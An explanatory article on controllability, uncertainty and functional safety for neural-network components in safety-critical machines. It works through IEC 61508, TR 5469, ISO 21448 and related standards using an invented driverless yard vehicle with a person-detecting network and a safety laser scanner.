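# Controllability and uncertainty management of AI-based systems in safety-critical operation

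## What controllability, uncertainty and functional safety mean

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can hurt people, damage the environment or cause some other catastrophe. Examples include aircraft, cars, railway signals, chemical plants and radiation therapy machines. Engineers have made some of these very safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the 2022 fatality risk in commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. To reach figures like that, engineers write down what each part must do and then check that the part does it.

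Neural networks are used in cars, avionics, medical imaging and mobile robots because they handle tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as recognising a person in a picture. Such a network is a learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out. Its errors are hard to predict, so engineers try to contain them from outside the network. They estimate how uncertain each output is, watch for outputs that look wrong, and keep a way to override them, such as a speed limiter, a backup controller or a person. Controllability is the property that makes this intervention possible. Functional safety is the established discipline in which engineers argue, often with numbers, that the intervention will work often enough.

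### Learned components and black boxes

A neural network consists of a model and its parameters. The model is the computing scheme, made up of layers of simple arithmetic in ordinary code. The parameters, often millions of numbers, determine what the model computes, and a training algorithm adjusts them until the outputs fit the training examples. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical reprint of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, attributes the difficulty of verifying a neural network to its parameters. Engineers can usually check the code as they would any other safety software. If an engineer chose the parameters by hand, as for a simple linear function, a reviewer can assess the knowledge behind them. But the parameters of a neural network are often too complex for anyone to understand, analyse or verify.

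Engineers call a neural network a black box because they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot tell from its internal workings what it will do next, even when they have access to every parameter. In a conventional program, an engineer can trace a wrong decision back to the line of code that caused it, but in a neural network the same trace ends in a very long sum of numbers with no evident meaning.

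Researchers can examine an image network by visualising what its inner layers respond to, or by covering random patches of a picture and recording how the output changes. These methods can help a great deal when investigators reconstruct an accident, but they fall well short of predicting the output for the next picture. Opacity is also a matter of degree. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, even decision trees, which have a reputation for being readable, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

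### The yard vehicle

The example from here on is an invented driverless vehicle that carries goods between the warehouses of a logistics yard at 4 m/s, about 14 km/h. A neural network detects people in images from a forward-facing camera, and conventional software uses those detections to choose speed and path. Warehouse staff and lorry drivers cross the yard on foot.

The vehicle also carries a safety laser scanner, a conventional protective device with no learned part. It sweeps a laser beam through a plane near the ground and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. When an object appears inside a preset protective field, the scanner stops the vehicle through its own circuit, regardless of the network's output.

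With the network, the vehicle can treat a person differently from a pallet and slow down for somebody who is still well outside the protective field. The scanner treats people and pallets alike and misses anything above or below its plane, but engineers can describe its behaviour completely. At this speed, the vehicle travels 2 m for every half second between a person appearing and the brakes taking effect.

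### Hazards, risks and safety functions

The vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. Harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving vehicle. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as a person stepping into the lane as the vehicle approaches. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

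Under these definitions, a system is safe if it is free from intolerable risk, even if some risk remains. How much risk is tolerable depends on the setting. The National Academies give the example of an aircraft, where the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use.

A safety function is meant to reach or maintain a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. The yard vehicle has both, with a red button that anyone can press as its emergency stop and the scanner's automatic stop as its protective stop. The word "specific" matters because the scanner's stop responds to a person in front of the vehicle at ankle height but does nothing about a crate sliding off the load bed.

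A safe state is a condition in which the system does not cause harm. For the yard vehicle, this is standstill in most places, though a vehicle stopped across a fire exit is less obviously safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent because it cannot simply stop.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety functions working correctly. Engineers can make a vehicle safe by design, for example by making it too slow and light to injure anyone. They can also add protective devices, which are the concern of functional safety, and then warning signs, which improve safety a little by informing people.

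Functional safety has traditionally dealt with failures. Egawa and Mariani define a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, and a failure as the loss of the required function, or operation other than as required. For example, a cracked camera lens is a fault that may lead to a failure such as a missed pedestrian. The network can also miss a pedestrian when nothing in the vehicle is abnormal. For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses such risks, which arise when a system operates as intended but encounters a situation beyond its capabilities.

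### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL) by how often they may fail. The level applies to the whole function, from sensor to brake, not to the machine. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the failure limits per demand (each occasion on which the function has to act) and the risk reduction they imply. The software company itemis gives the limits per hour. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs puts the boundary between the two scales at one demand a year.

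| SIL | Probability of failure per demand (low demand) | Factor by which risk falls | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) | Hourly limit in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | under one in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | under one in 1 million hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | under one in 10 million hours |
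| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | under one in 100 million hours |

People walk into the scanner's field many times a day, so the hourly column applies to the yard vehicle. A stop function at the weak end of SIL 2 has one dangerous failure in a million hours. A machine that runs 4,000 hours a year would therefore have one such failure in 250 years, and a fleet of fifty would have one every five years.

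The per-demand figures come from a simple calculation. If a part develops dangerous hidden defects at a rate λ and technicians test it at intervals T, a defect goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, and the probability that the part will not work when needed is roughly λT/2. The 61508 Association works through an example of a pressure cut-off from the process industry. Each valve assembly has λ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested annually, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.009, or one failure in about 110 demands.

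Either of the two valves can stop the flow, but the Association assumes that a tenth of valve failures hit both at once. It therefore arrives at 0.00105 for the pair, rather than the square of the single-valve figure, which would apply if the valves failed independently. About nine tenths of the 0.00105 comes from shared failures. The complete function reduces risk by a factor of 777. A more cautious assumption about shared failures among the pressure sensors lowers the factor to 717, and allowing for tests that overlook some defects lowers it to 295. The hardware and the grade, SIL 2, are the same in all three calculations.

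The control computer accounts for about 0.15 percent of the total in the first version of this calculation. It looks almost perfect because the calculation covers only random hardware failures. IEC 61508 classes a programming mistake as a systematic failure, which follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. SIST's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the Slovenian issue of the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Developers may nonetheless claim the target figure if they have met all of the standard's requirements. The next section examines how well this approach works for a component without a written specification. The 2010 edition is still in force. Genorma's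 *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of European and international standards, gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the third edition.

### Three senses of controllability

Control theorists, car makers and the authors of AI standards all use the word controllability, and they mean different things by it.

In control theory it concerns what inputs can do to a system. Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea around 1960. Describe the system by a list of n numbers x, its state, which changes according to

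ẋ = Ax + Bu,

where u is the input and the matrices A and B say how state and input drive the change. The system is controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in finite time. For linear systems there is an exact test: the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] must have rank n, which means that the input, directly or through the system's own dynamics, reaches every direction in which the state can vary.

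For the yard vehicle on a straight lane, the state is position and speed, and the input is acceleration. The test matrix has rank 2, which equals the number of state variables, so the vehicle is controllable. If the state also includes the position of a pedestrian who ignores the vehicle, there are three variables but the rank is still 2. The scene as a whole is then not controllable, because accelerating or braking the vehicle does not change the pedestrian's position.

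ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, uses the word for something people do. When a car malfunctions, can the driver, or someone else involved, still avert the harm? Engineers assign each hazardous event a class:

| Class | Meaning | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | no percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
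| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to below 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | below 90% |

A radio that suddenly turns loud would fall in C0, and steering that swerves by itself at motorway speed would fall in C3. The controllability class, the severity of the harm and the exposure to the situation together determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

The vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines controllability as the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in the system's functioning. ISO/IEC's draft *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023) builds on this definition in more detail, and was published in April 2024 as the specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024). The draft defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent that performs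 a control. In the yard, the worker at the red button and the scanner's stop circuit are both controllers. A control point is a part of the system's interface where the controller can act, such as a switch. TS 8200 also has a framework for passing control between agents, which is covered in the later section on specifying interventions.

From here on, controllability without a qualifier has this last meaning, with the added condition that the agent must be able to intervene in time. This excludes much of what people ordinarily call control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which mostly detects and remedies failures afterwards or works through policy. A manager who reads the yard vehicle's logs every Friday therefore exercises oversight. The paper also warns of arrangements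 in which a person approves each decision of an automated process that its builders never designed to respect that person's judgement. A button that nobody could press in time would be a similar case.

A highly automated system can still be controllable. The yard vehicle, for example, drives its rounds alone, but people can still stop it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text uses a scale from ISO/IEC 22989, in which a system that performs its entire mission without external intervention has "full automation". Only a system that can change its own goals or operating domain without outside control is "autonomous".

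The other two senses remain useful. Kalman's identifies a physical limit on any intervention, since no agent can bring about a state that the available inputs cannot reach. However, his definition allows inputs of any force and any finite amount of time, while a pedestrian needs the vehicle to stop with ordinary brakes within a second or two. It also assumes that engineers know A and B. Manheim and Homewood conclude from this that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. Engineers know the dynamics of the yard vehicle's wheels and brakes very well and those of the network's behaviour hardly at all, which is a good reason to place the control points at the brakes.

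The ISO 26262 sense of controllability matters wherever the plan relies on a person to avert harm. A driverless vehicle has no driver to do this, but a remote operator or a worker near the button may have to, and someone must then ask what share of people would succeed. If 90 percent succeed, the failure rate is one in ten, and a device that failed that often would just miss SIL 1. This comparison is rough, because the standards offer no such conversion and the two figures rest on different kinds of evidence.

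### Kinds of uncertainty

A trained network is normally deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. The uncertainty is about whether that output matches reality, and it has at least three sources, each with a different remedy.

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the world, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. At dusk, a distant person covers only a handful of grey pixels, and camera noise determines whether they look like a leg or a post. Because legs and posts can look the same at that distance, no amount of further training can resolve the ambiguity. A better sensor might resolve it, and so might driving more slowly until the object is closer.

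Some uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and is called epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the developers collected all their training images in summer, and in November the staff put on hooded rain capes. The people are clearly visible, but the network misses some of them because the training data did not determine how it should respond to that outline. More data does help here, provided somebody notices the gap. The Bureau of Indian Standards text discusses a version of this as data drift, where the inputs in operation move away from those in training, for instance with the seasons or after a technician replaces a sensor.

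The remaining source is a wrong or incomplete specification. The developers told their annotators to mark "pedestrians", and the annotators marked everyone who was standing or walking, which excluded a mechanic lying half under a trailer. The network does not detect him, but the test set counts the omission as correct, so the measured error rates look fine. A sharper camera or another million images labelled by the same rule would not help. Someone has to recognise that the requirement was wrong and rewrite it.

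A specification that is correct when approved can also become wrong later. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a model that determines the minimum safe distance to an operator. If the factory speeds up the machine, the sensor readings stay the same, but the old distance is no longer sufficient. The text adds that because the definition of a safety function depends on the specification, a vague specification can undermine even the statement of what level of safety would be tolerable. It concludes that operation in complex and incompletely defined surroundings brings a new type of uncertainty that current functional safety assessments do not cover.

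Whether uncertainty comes from chance or from lack of knowledge depends partly on the equipment. The ambiguity of grey pixels at dusk is irreducible for the camera alone, but a sensor that measures distance can resolve some of it. The specification gap is harder to close. An uncertainty estimate is the number a system attaches to an output to indicate how likely it is to be wrong, and the labels define "wrong". The estimate can reflect chance fairly well and lack of knowledge to some extent. For the mechanic under the trailer, the system may well report high confidence that no pedestrian is there, which is correct under the specification. The scanner would still stop for him if part of him crossed its plane inside the protective field, because its circuit does not depend on a definition of a pedestrian.

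## Why functional safety methods do not carry over to learned components

Suppose a worker crouches in the yard vehicle's lane to pick up a dropped label, and the network fails to detect them. The scanner may still stop the vehicle, but without the earlier slowdown that a standing person would have triggered. An engineer who investigates finds a clean lens, working hardware and software that ran as written, so there is nothing to repair. The methods in IEC 61508 offer little help with this kind of miss because they address broken parts and human design mistakes.

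### What the conventional method assumes

Functional safety once dealt mainly with random hardware failures. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the focus moved to design mistakes when engineers began writing safety functions in software. Engineers now usually follow a process drawn as a V. On the descending side, they derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis and divide them among the parts of the system. They build the parts at the bottom, then test each level against its requirements on the ascending side. For the scanner, one requirement might be that the stop circuit opens within a stated time when an object of a stated diameter enters the protective field. A reviewer can find the code that does this, and a technician can test it by holding a test rod in the field.

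The process rests on four assumptions:

- Engineers can write a specification complete enough that a part which meets it is safe.
- Every failure is either a random hardware fault or a design fault that someone can find and remove.
- Reviewers can read the software and trace each piece of it to a requirement.
- A standard can list in tables, by SIL, which development methods are good enough.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), states that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe in all its functions. It adds that AI components will need other safety arguments because developers build them so differently.

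TR 5469, the international report that the Bureau reprinted, lists five verification problems in clause 9.2: the lack of a prior specification, behaviour that engineers cannot separate into parts, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift. Together, these problems undermine all four assumptions.

### A specification made of examples

The network's developers supplied images in which annotators had drawn boxes around the people, but never wrote down what a person looks like. The National Academies therefore describe the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples. The Bureau of Indian Standards text points out that this makes tracing difficult, because there are no individual statements to trace a particular behaviour to. A developer who has to show which requirement covers crouching people can only point to the images that contain some.

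Such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on what the National Academies call a form of smoothness: an input between two training examples should produce an answer between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave this way. A network may also have learned something other than what its developers intended. The Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used background snow as evidence of bears. The yard network might similarly rely on the yellow vests that most of the staff wear.

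An annex to TR 5469 uses the goal of detecting all pedestrians on a road to show how hard it is to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. As a way around this difficulty, the annex mentions two existing standards for protective sensors, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, which define person detection through measurable quantities. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply such a requirement to any software, learned or not.

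The Bureau of Indian Standards text also describes a driverless warehouse truck that resembles the yard vehicle, except that its protective stop depends on a network that estimates how far away everything in the camera image is. Conventional software then checks whether anything is too close. Engineers can measure the true distance to an object, whereas what counts as a "person" depends on the annotators' rule. The truck treats a crouching worker as an obstacle like any other. The specification is therefore narrower, but it still has gaps. Developers must decide which images to train on and how many, what to do if the real warehouse looks different from those images, and how pixel errors relate to the limits in the sensor standards. The stop function also does not distinguish a person from a pallet, which was the reason for using a network in the yard vehicle.

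### Failures that are neither random nor ordinary mistakes

The same image would produce the same miss every time, so the missed worker is not a random failure. It fits the definition of a systematic failure fairly well, since only a change to the design will remove it. But the standard's measures against systematic failures are meant to catch human error, such as a wrong sign typed by a programmer. Here the developers may have followed their procedures correctly and still produced a network that misses crouching people.

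Engineers could instead treat the misses statistically, as they do hardware failures. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls this approach relatively novel. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) accepts that statistical techniques could work in theory but describes their use on safety-related software as controversial. He adds that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle black-box software.

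A network's errors are not independent of one another. Suppose a network misses a person in one image out of 100 and the camera takes ten images a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be one in ten billion. But five images span only half a second, and a crouching worker may hold the same posture in all of them. If the posture caused the first miss, it will probably cause the other four. The pair of valves in the previous section had the same weakness, because a shared cause could make both fail.

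An average detection rate can also hide failures on rare cases. If one person in 200 in the test images is crouching, a network could miss every crouching person and still detect 99.5 percent of people. The National Academies warn that statistical learning tends to trade performance on rare cases for a low overall error rate. They suggest dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each.

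The network's behaviour is also hard to predict, although its algorithm is deterministic. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) attributes this partly to nonlinearity. Nonlinearity lets a large network approximate almost any relation between input and output, but it also means that a slight change in the image can change the output considerably. If the network detects a crouching worker at 12 m, engineers cannot assume that it will do so at 11 m.

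### Separation, coverage and drift

In conventional safety software, engineers assign one or more countermeasures to each hazard and usually design them not to interfere with each other, so that they can test each one separately. Developers cannot test a correction to a neural network separately, because retraining can change any of its parameters. If they add 2,000 images of crouching people and retrain, the network may now detect crouching people but miss some people in rain capes whom it detected before. The developers therefore have to test everything again.

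Test coverage, the measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, loses much of its meaning for learned components. In conventional software, the structure of the code corresponds to some degree to the requirements, and testers derive tests from both. If a vehicle must slow down near a gate, for example, its control software probably contains a branch for that case, and a coverage tool will show whether any test reached it. A neural network typically has no such branches. Every image passes through much the same arithmetic, so a single picture of an empty yard could achieve full statement coverage without testing whether the network detects crouching people.

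Drift, the last problem in clause 9.2, can make even a thorough verification outdated as the yard changes. Retraining may help, but engineers must then verify the new parameters. The later section on updates in service covers how they manage this.

### Which IEC 61508-3 techniques still apply

Annex A of TR 5469 reviews the tables of techniques in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, and comments on how well each technique suits AI. It often distinguishes elements that do not depend on the application, such as mathematical libraries, from those that do, mainly the trained model. The table below summarises the comments most relevant to a neural network, taken from the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

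| Technique | Libraries and other conventional code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards and restricted language features | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Applicable | Can be difficult, and covers the possible inputs poorly |
| Structural test coverage | Applicable | Applicable to the code that describes the model, but less informative |
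| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code | Hardly possible for the whole application |
| Limits on module size and complexity | Applicable | Need new measures, such as numbers of nodes, connections or layers |
| Tracing from system safety requirements to software requirements | Applicable | Sometimes difficult, because the requirement itself is hard to define |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable | Applicable with a defined target probability and a systematically specified test set |
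| Independent monitors | Applicable | Applicable, with attention to differences in training data as well as software |

The annex is useful for the conventional code around the network. It mentions that developers can train a model with a general-purpose tool such as TensorFlow, which is hard to certify, and then use a certified tool, TensorRT, to convert the model into the program that runs in the machine.

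The annex is a much weaker guide to the network itself. It formally covers only elements that developers can build and review under existing standards, and according to the main text of TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to fall outside that group. Many entries state only that a technique is applicable. One such technique is equivalence-class testing, in which testers divide the inputs into groups that the software should treat alike and try a few from each. Testers may well put all crouching people in daylight into one group, but they have no assurance that the network treats everyone in that group alike.

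TR 5469 therefore draws evidence from the data and the development process. The Bureau of Indian Standards text has developers check whether the data include every hazardous scenario from the risk analysis, whether the test data cover its reasonable variations, and whether there are enough diverse examples of each. Developers also check whether the results remain stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant.

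Covering every combination of variations quickly requires too many tests. If the developers describe the yard by six attributes, say posture, clothing, light, distance, background and weather, with five values each, there are 15,625 combinations. For moderately strict requirements, the text suggests pairwise coverage, where every pair of values occurs together at least once. A well-chosen set of 25 combinations achieves this, but it can include at most a fifth of the 125 ways to combine posture, clothing and light, so a crouching person in a rain cape at dusk may well be absent. For the strictest requirements, the text considers covering triples too.

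### Choosing methods by SIL

Adler and Klaes (2022) doubt that adding tables of methods for neural networks at each SIL to the standard would work. Their paper, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, came out of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI.

The methods in a new table should be about as effective for neural networks as the old methods are for programs at the same SIL. But the existing standards do not state how effective their software methods are. The failure probabilities for each SIL apply only to random hardware faults, so there is no figure for the new methods to match.

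Adler and Klaes also compare failure probabilities. A SIL 4 function may fail on one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks misclassify between one input in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. These rates are from 2022 and depend heavily on the task. The comparison is also rough, because a misclassified image is not necessarily a failed safety function. The vehicle may recognise the person in the next image, or it may mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist and brake anyway. SIL 4 is also the strictest grade, and a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands would fall within SIL 2. The lack of a measure of effectiveness seems the more serious obstacle, because more accurate networks would not provide one.

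One proposal is to replace the tables with a safety case. Developers would first argue that conventional software can hardly replace the network, then that the rest of the system limits the consequences of its errors, and finally that the network's own failure probability is low enough. This would let developers choose measures that suit the particular machine, but it would make assessment less uniform. Participants in ExamAI project discussions raised the concern that two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same argument.

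### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

Car makers faced a similar gap before the current work on AI standards. According to Adler and Klaes, ISO 26262 did not sufficiently cover functions that depend on high situational awareness, such as driver assistance. Car makers responded with ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".

In March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin's account of the crash does not depend on a broken part. In that account, the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's braking system in favour of its own, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

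ISO 21448 gives engineers terms for analysing such cases. Nolte and colleagues apply them to a hypothetical automated car that passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them:

- The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians it cannot see.
- The specification insufficiency is that nobody specified hidden areas as places where pedestrians may be.
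- The triggering condition, which turns the weakness into a hazard, is that a pedestrian is in fact there.

The remedy is to add hidden areas to the specification and require the car to respond to them, for example by slowing down. For the yard vehicle, the triggering condition would be a person crouching in the lane, and the functional insufficiency would be the network's poor detection of crouching people.

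The safety analysis can now include the incident even though no part failed. But engineers still have to think of the triggering condition or find it by testing, and they may not know in advance that crouching is a problem for this network.

### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for the data

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, defines an AI model as a construct that generates predictions or inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues prefer this to the definition in the EU's AI Act, which is so broad that it could cover any sufficiently complex rule-based program.

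In the parked-vehicle example, the specification leads to requirements for the training data. If the car must respond to hidden areas and learns to perceive its surroundings from images, the training set must contain labelled hidden areas. A similar analysis of the yard would require labelled images of crouching people, and a reviewer could check for them before training starts.

But ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already analysed the whole vehicle and written its safety requirements. According to Nolte and colleagues, it requires a traceable connection between those requirements and the AI component but gives no method for making one. For the yard vehicle, engineers would have to turn "do not hit anyone" into a maximum share of crouching people that the network may miss at 10 m. That share depends on speed, braking distance, the scanner and how often people crouch in the lane,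 and there is no established procedure for combining these. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies only to road vehicles, so the makers of the yard vehicle could borrow from it but could not claim to comply with it.

### How new the problem is

Nolte and colleagues, who work at TU Braunschweig and several German companies, think that researchers and standards bodies separate AI problems too strictly from other safety problems. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped process described above. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open environment breaks it too. Developers cannot foresee everything that will happen on a public road, whether they write the driving software by hand or train it. The hidden pedestrian supports this point, because a hand-written program without a rule for hidden areas would also hit her. Nolte and colleagues accept that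 some difficulties are specific to AI, including black-box behaviour, sensitivity to small input changes and the question of whether a data set is sufficient.

Adler and Klaes treat the open environment, such as a work yard full of cyclists and other moving objects, as a separate problem from the lack of suitable methods for AI. The National Academies also discuss open environments but put more weight on the shortcomings of the learned component. Its validity depends on training data that vary in every important way that unfamiliar inputs will later differ, and nobody can check this before deployment. The National Academies conclude that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across the operating domain.

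If the operator fences the yard, admits only trained staff and keeps a complete list of the vehicles inside, the environment becomes much less open. However, the network may still miss a crouching worker, and engineers still cannot find the cause by reading its parameters. This supports the view of Adler and Klaes and the National Academies that learned components need methods that functional safety does not yet have. If the yard instead stays open and hand-written software replaces the network, the crouching worker may be easier to deal with. But the software can still mishandle a child on a scooter who appears from behind a trailer if nobody considered children when writing the rules. This supports Nolte and colleagues, who want engineers to analyse the behaviour of the whole vehicle before they consider how to build each part.

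For the yard vehicle, that analysis can show that people crouch in the lane and that the vehicle must stop for them, but not that the network will detect them. The engineers therefore have to decide how much to rely on the network and how much on the scanner to trigger a stop.

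## Deciding how far safety may depend on the learned component

The engineers can make the network responsible for stopping the yard vehicle, or they can leave that to the scanner and let the network only steer and slow down. They have to choose before designing anything else, because the choice determines what they must later prove. They need strong evidence about the network if nothing else would stop the vehicle from hitting a person the network missed. If the scanner detects everyone the network misses and stops the vehicle in time, they mainly need evidence about the scanner, which is far easier to obtain.

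### Usage levels and technology classes

Clause 6 of TR 5469 contains a classification scheme for this decision. The Bureau of Indian Standards text presents the scheme as an example, not a rule. One axis is the usage level, or how closely the AI technology is connected to a safety function. The yard examples are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example in the yard |
|---|---|---|
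| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The network triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A learned program checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes part of the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only during development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
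| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The network's errors change how often the scanner has to stop the vehicle |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A learned program counts parcels on a separate computer |

The other axis is the technology class. In class I, engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards do not fully cover the technology, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, the standards do not fully cover it and engineers cannot identify such methods. One component may contain elements of different classes. For example, the libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

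The two axes together give this result:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards apply | Engineers add a suitable set of requirements for the level | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply |

The scheme offers no way to justify using a class III component at level C, just as it offers none at level A1. If engineers cannot find adequate methods for a network, moving it out of the safety function does not help if it still affects that function indirectly. They have to isolate it completely, which brings it to level D, the only level at which the scheme allows a component to keep learning in service.

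The boundary between classes II and III is less definite than it appears in the table because it depends on the "necessary" risk reduction. The same network could reasonably be class II where it only has to halve a risk and class III where it has to cut the risk by a factor of 1,000. The scheme has no threshold for the size of the reduction and no axis for the severity of the harm.

### Classifying the yard vehicle twice

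In the first case, the scanner ensures safety and the network only steers and slows the vehicle. If the network can make it harder for the scanner to ensure safety, the system is level C, even though it looks like level D.

An error in the network could cause a collision by making the vehicle travel too fast for its protective field. If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 6 m to stop from 4 m/s, and the engineers can set the field accordingly. From 6 m/s it needs 12 m. If a network error led the control software to choose 6 m/s, the vehicle would hit a person at the edge of the field even though the scanner worked perfectly. A conventional speed limiter that holds the vehicle to 4 m/s prevents this.

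The network also affects how often the scanner has to act, since each person the network misses may mean another protective stop. A few more stops hardly change the result, because the hourly scale used for the scanner's stop already assumes that somebody will need the function soon after it fails. With the speed limiter in place, the engineers have a fair argument for level D, although an assessor might object that frequent hard stops wear out the brakes.

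Suppose the vehicle also passes a loading dock, where lorry drivers sit on the edge with their legs drawn up. They are above the scanner's plane, and the vehicle's load can hit them. If the network alone has to detect them and stop the vehicle, its usage level is A1. The engineers must then show that the network is class II for this task, which means finding methods that make its misses rare enough. Engineers can learn little about a neural network from test coverage, so this would be difficult even at SIL 2, where the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours.

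If they fail, the network is class III, and they cannot use it for this purpose under the scheme. But they can still change the vehicle or the yard. A second scanner at chest height would detect the drivers without a learned component, and a railing would keep them off the edge.

### Minimising trust or establishing it

The two versions of the yard vehicle reflect two schools of thought, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the dependability perspective and the trustworthiness perspective. Engineers who take the dependability perspective try to minimise the trust they place in the AI. They surround it with simpler systems, called guards, and develop at least some of these by conventional methods. Those who take the trustworthiness perspective try to establish trust in the AI itself by analysing, testing and restricting it. Most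 projects fall between the two.

The best argument for minimising trust in the learned component is that nobody knows how to justify much of that trust. Conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component works, which engineers do not have for a neural network. Testing cannot easily make up for this. Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule of thumb that if a system has run for n hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is about one half. A fleet of 50 yard vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would need five years to accumulate a million hours. Even if the network made no dangerous error in that time, by this rule the chance of another million hours without one would be only about one half. The developers would probably retrain the network before then and have to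 restart the count.

If conventional development has made engineers 95 percent confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning applies to learned components, because nobody can yet provide the assurance it requires.

Safety does not have to depend on the learned component if a guard can check safety without using AI. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave that space, and a conventional guidance system can then override the AI. Engineers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus has to recognise cyclists and pedestrians on a public road, but it needs much less sophisticated perception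 on its own track.

The reason to establish trust in the learned component is that it can do things simple guards cannot. The yard network can slow the vehicle gently before a person reaches the scanner's field, which may be safer than a hard stop if the load is likely to slide forward. More importantly, no simple guard can protect against some hazards, and a network that can detect them is better than nothing. Engineers who want to rely on the network can still follow much of the conventional process by writing requirements for what it must perceive, identifying the hazards of misperception, and assembling training data that cover both.

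### Where independent checks run out

Self-driving cars show the limits of minimising trust. Their software usually has a perception part, which builds a model of the surroundings, and an action part, which uses the model to decide what to do. Conventional software can check the actions quite well, for example by rejecting any path that passes within 1 m of a person. But if the perception part misses the person, the model does not contain them and the check will accept a path straight through them.

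The guard needs its own information about the surroundings to catch this error. A laser scanner can provide it for detecting solid obstacles, but no similarly simple device can determine whether a traffic light is red or a cyclist is about to turn.

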